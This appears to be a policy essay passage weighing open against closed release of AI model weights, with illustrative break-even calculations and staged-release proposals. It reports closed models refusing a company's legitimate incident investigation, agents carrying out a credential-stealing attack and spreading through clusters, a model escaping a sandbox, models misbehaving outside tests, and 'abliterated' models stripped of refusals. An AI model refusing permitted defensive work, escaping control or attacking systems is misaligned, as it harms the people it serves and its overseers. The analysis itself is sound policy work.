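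The newest American measure, a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A source told The Business Times that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until the middle of 2027 as a result. The rule may therefore mean fewer new Chinese weights, whether or not Beijing wants to publish them, but it does not affect copies of older models. It could even keep those in use for longer, since people often switch models when a better one comes out.

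## Weighing earlier discovery against lost recall

Outsiders may find a fault in an open model sooner than the developer of a closed model would find it alone, but their repair will not reach every copy. Whether the open or the closed model does less harm depends on how much sooner outsiders find the fault and how long people keep using the unrepaired copies.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a closed model and an open one have the same fault and equal use, and count the harm from one month of full use as one unit. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The closed developer finds the fault after 12 months and corrects it for everyone, so the total harm is 12 units. Outsiders find the open model's fault after 4 months, and somebody publishes a repair at once. The repair reaches 73.5% of the model's use, the figure from the earlier invented example of a large model. The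 other 26.5% stays faulty for the rest of the model's service life. If that lasts *R* months, the open model's total harm is

4 + 0.265 × *R*

The open model does less harm than the closed one if *R*, the months of use left after the repair, is under about 30, because 0.265 × *R* is then less than 8. The closed model does 12 units of harm. The open one does about 10.4 if 24 months of use are left and about 13.5 if 36 are left.

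The break-even time is the outsiders' head start in months divided by the residual share. Doubling the head start therefore helps as much as halving the residual share. For the small model in the earlier example, which had a residual share of 66.5%, the break-even time is only 12 months.

Nobody knows how long a typical faulty copy would stay in use. Customers using hosted versions of Meta's Llama models stopped using them within months, but many scientists kept using Llama.

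### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the large-model example as it was. These numbers are invented too.

| Change to the example | Open model does less harm if *R* is under | The change favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | |
| One running copy is enough for a disaster | 8 months | Closed release |
| Harm from the same use doubles every year | 20 months | Closed release |
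| Outsiders find the fault no sooner than the closed developer | 0 months | Closed release |
| Every holder refuses the repair | 8 months | Closed release |
| Holders take three months on average to install the repair | 22 months | Closed release |
| The open model has a quarter more use | 21 months | Closed release |
| The closed developer takes 24 months to find the fault | 75 months | Open release |
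| Use of the faulty version halves every year | No limit | Open release |

A fault might do no harm until it causes a single catastrophe, such as shutting down a power grid. If the monthly risk is proportional to the model's use, the break-even time is still 30 months, because correcting some of the use removes some of the risk. But one running copy might be enough to cause the catastrophe, for example if the model can spread to other machines. Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe each month that anyone runs the faulty version. The closed model, corrected after 12 months, has about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. The open model, with 24 months of use left after the repair, has about a 25% chance, because the risk continues until no one runs a faulty copy.

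Harm from an old copy may also grow over time, because its owner may later let it send emails, run programs or make payments, even though the copy does not become more capable by itself. If the harm from a given amount of use doubles every year, the months after the repair count for more than the months that early discovery saved. This effect would be weaker if owners usually switched to a newer model when they added new tools.

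The least certain assumption is that outsiders find the fault eight months sooner. Experiments show that access to weights sometimes helps auditors, but prompting alone has found many faults, and outsiders can prompt a closed model too. The developer of a closed model can also monitor its customers' conversations, which is how OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days. If the faults in the open and closed models are found at the same time, the open model does more harm, however short its remaining life. But the developer of a closed model might overlook a fault for two years, or leave it alone because customers like it, and outsiders could do little about that.

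Some holders will refuse a repair, and a few even remove the safeguards a model already has. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version", meaning one altered so that it stops refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term. These models are weak evidence about who would refuse a repair for misalignment, because the count does not measure how much people use them and their users want a model without restrictions.

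The last row of the table is the most favourable to openness. If the remaining use of the faulty version halves every year, the open model causes at most about 8.6 units of harm in total, however long a few people keep using it. The total would pass 12 units only if the halving time exceeded 21 months. Hosted models seem to lose users faster than that, but models built into other products may not.

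Most of the changes in the table favour closed release, but that is weak evidence for it because some changes are much more likely than others. The case for open release is strongest when an ordinary fault occurs in a large hosted model that customers soon replace, and weakest when a small model runs on many private machines or a single copy of the faulty model can cause a catastrophe.

### Benefits outside the comparison

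The calculation assumes a faulty model, but open release also has benefits when a model has no serious fault. With 36 months of use left after the repair, the open model in the example does about 1.5 units more harm than the closed one. If one release in ten has such a fault, the average extra harm is about 0.15 units per release, and the other benefits of openness only have to outweigh that. The extra harm could be far larger for a fault that could cause a catastrophe.

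One of these benefits is that defenders can use open models when closed ones refuse to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company investigated an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out that month. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The log of their actions contained more than 17,000 events.

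Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models. This required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attack data or credentials in that data left its systems.

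At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to its own model evaluation five days later. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The analyst Justin Sherman notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) that an American company had thus used a Chinese model against an American one.

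Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it distributes them, but it gives a specific reason why the closed models failed. A closed provider could remove that obstacle by vetting investigators in advance. GLM-5.2 would keep its second advantage, because using a closed model would still mean sending the attack data to the provider's servers. The speed came from using AI, and a closed model that accepted the requests might have been just as fast. Hugging Face writes that the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

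The company advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. Having one ready would also protect a business against losing its supplier. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, customers with a tested open model could have moved their most urgent work to it. According to Dataconomy, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 partly in response to restrictions on American AI services.

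However, a company can easily forget to update a reserve model that it never uses, and might then run the faulty version for the first time during an emergency. It could avoid this by checking for repairs on a fixed schedule.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The companies that defended open release in July 2026 accept that recall is a problem. Their letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that weights leave the developer's control on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter followed the debut of Kimi K3 and came while the Trump administration was considering action against open models. PPC Land reports that it had 77 signatories when Amodei answered it on 27 July. A later copy lists more than 200.

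The companies argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also warn that if everyone depended on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure and could fail without outsiders noticing. The signatories include OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, but also Hugging Face, GMI Cloud and DoorDash, which distribute, host or use open ones.

They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Such protections suit closed models better than open ones, because evidence of harm may emerge only after the weights are public.

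In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights can strengthen competition and give customers more control, but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, one copy of such a model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

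Amodei also argues that stopping American businesses from using open models would not make anyone safer, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This argument works well for misuse but less well for misalignment, which he mentions in the same passage, because a misaligned model can do damage inside a legitimate business. A ban would reduce that damage, but it would also take away the benefits of models that aren't misaligned.

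Instead, Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. But tests can miss faults. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

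The Next Web reports that, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations early use of its cyber models without giving them the weights. Anthropic can therefore withdraw these models, but it also decides who can use them. It has a commercial interest in the debate because it competes with open models, though Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal.

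Chinese scholars who favour a negative list take a position between Amodei and the companies. Huang Li's proposed list covers abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, that could let a few copies left after a recall do great harm. It would therefore restrict the release of models whose recall matters most and leave developers free to publish others, though some of those could still be misaligned.

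### Service first, weights later

Staged release is a compromise between never publishing a model's weights and publishing them immediately. A developer first offers the model as a service, widens access in steps, and publishes the weights only if no serious fault appears. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models and expects that some weights may be available only to verified users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends a tiered approach.

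In the example, a staged release would do less harm than either alternative if testers found the fault in month 4, while the weights were still private. The developer could correct the model for everyone, so the total harm would be 4 units. It could then publish only the corrected weights.

Different kinds of access can reveal different faults. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by an American developer of open models, describes several stages:

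- Selected defenders use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
- Vetted defenders train it further on the developer's machines, which can show how later training changes its behavior.
- Vetted researchers examine its weights and internal activity.
- The public uses a monitored service, so the developer can see what goes wrong in ordinary conversations.

The public stage is especially useful for detecting misalignment, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may misbehave in real use. The developer can also revoke access or change the model at any point during this stage. But a hosted service does not show everything that will happen after the weights are published. Someone may compress the weights badly, merge them with another model or connect them to unusual tools, and a patient attacker can behave well until the weights are available.

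Thinking Machines tested its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before release. Four outside organisations took part, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, to see what people could do with them once the safeguards were gone. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This comparison is useful for assessing dangerous abilities, but a new model can have a fault that the existing ones lack.

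Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards. Their framework leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But open release can make loss of control harder to stop, even if it does not make it more likely. If a published model turns out to be unacceptable, Tse and colleagues can offer only responses by the wider ecosystem, such as hosts and platforms.

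Developers could also give users only part of a model. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which some of the model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer could end access by turning off its part. But the two machines have to communicate for every piece of text the model produces, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if those layers are small. Encrypted models are even less practical, because current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

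### How long to wait

The right length for a service-only period depends on how quickly people find faults. Suppose that the chance of finding a particular fault is the same every month and that it takes *m* months on average to find. The chance of finding it during a service-only period of *s* months is then

1 − e^(−*s*/*m*)

The table uses the 12 months and 4 months from the break-even example as averages.

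| Length of service-only period | Average discovery time 12 months | Average discovery time 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4% | 11% |
| 3 months | 22% | 53% |
| 6 months | 39% | 78% |
| 12 months | 63% | 95% |

On these assumptions, three months with effective outside researchers reveal more than six months without them. A developer could therefore shorten the wait by giving researchers access to the weights early. But the second column may be too optimistic, because a small group of vetted researchers could be slower than the larger group that might examine a published model.

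A few cases give a rough idea of how long faults take to become public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after launching the model, and news of its escape from a British sandbox came 11 days later, so a service-only period of just over three weeks would have included the news. About two months after GLM-5.3's release, Irregular reported that the model was breaking its rules. CrowdStrike reported R1's insecure code for Tibet ten months after DeepSeek published the weights. These are the dates of public reports, and the researchers must have found the faults somewhat earlier. The cases also exclude any faults that nobody has found.

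Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, mainly as a precaution against misuse. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had helped find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. When it announced the model, it had disclosed only 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, news.baeke.info (2026) reports.

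To disclose the rest before the weights came out, Z.ai would have had to publish about 170 vulnerabilities a day. Some of the confidential ones may already have been repaired, since the software's maintainers may have received private warnings. Still, two weeks is very little time for so many repairs, and it is even less likely to be enough to discover a rare form of misalignment.

### What waiting costs

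Delay has drawbacks for users, as the Hugging Face attack shows. Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, before it published the weights. If Z.ai had kept the weights private for three months from that date, Hugging Face could not have downloaded them when it was attacked in July. It would have needed special access from Z.ai or would have had to use a weaker open model.

Users who can't send their data to an outside service, or who want protection against losing their supplier, would also have to wait. By Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026, a three-month delay would widen the gap between open and closed models from about four months to seven. Thinking Machines warns that the stages have to move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from a model that is already out of date.

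Developers have to pay for the machines that run the service, which is harder for Chinese companies with few advanced chips. They may also lose attention to a competitor that publishes first. But they can earn money from subscribers during the service-only period. Z.ai's early sale of GLM-5.2 suggests that a short period of this kind can make commercial sense even when no safety rule requires it.

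A longer wait is harder to justify to managers if competitors do not also wait. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software. A laboratory that intends to publish its weights cannot restrict access permanently, so it has to decide when it has learned enough. Thinking Machines admits it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

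A common waiting period would remove some of the competitive pressure. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce could attach one to the automatic licences it has proposed for open releases, and require developers to report any misalignment they find during the wait. But both requirements would apply only to models covered by the export controls, which exclude most small ones.
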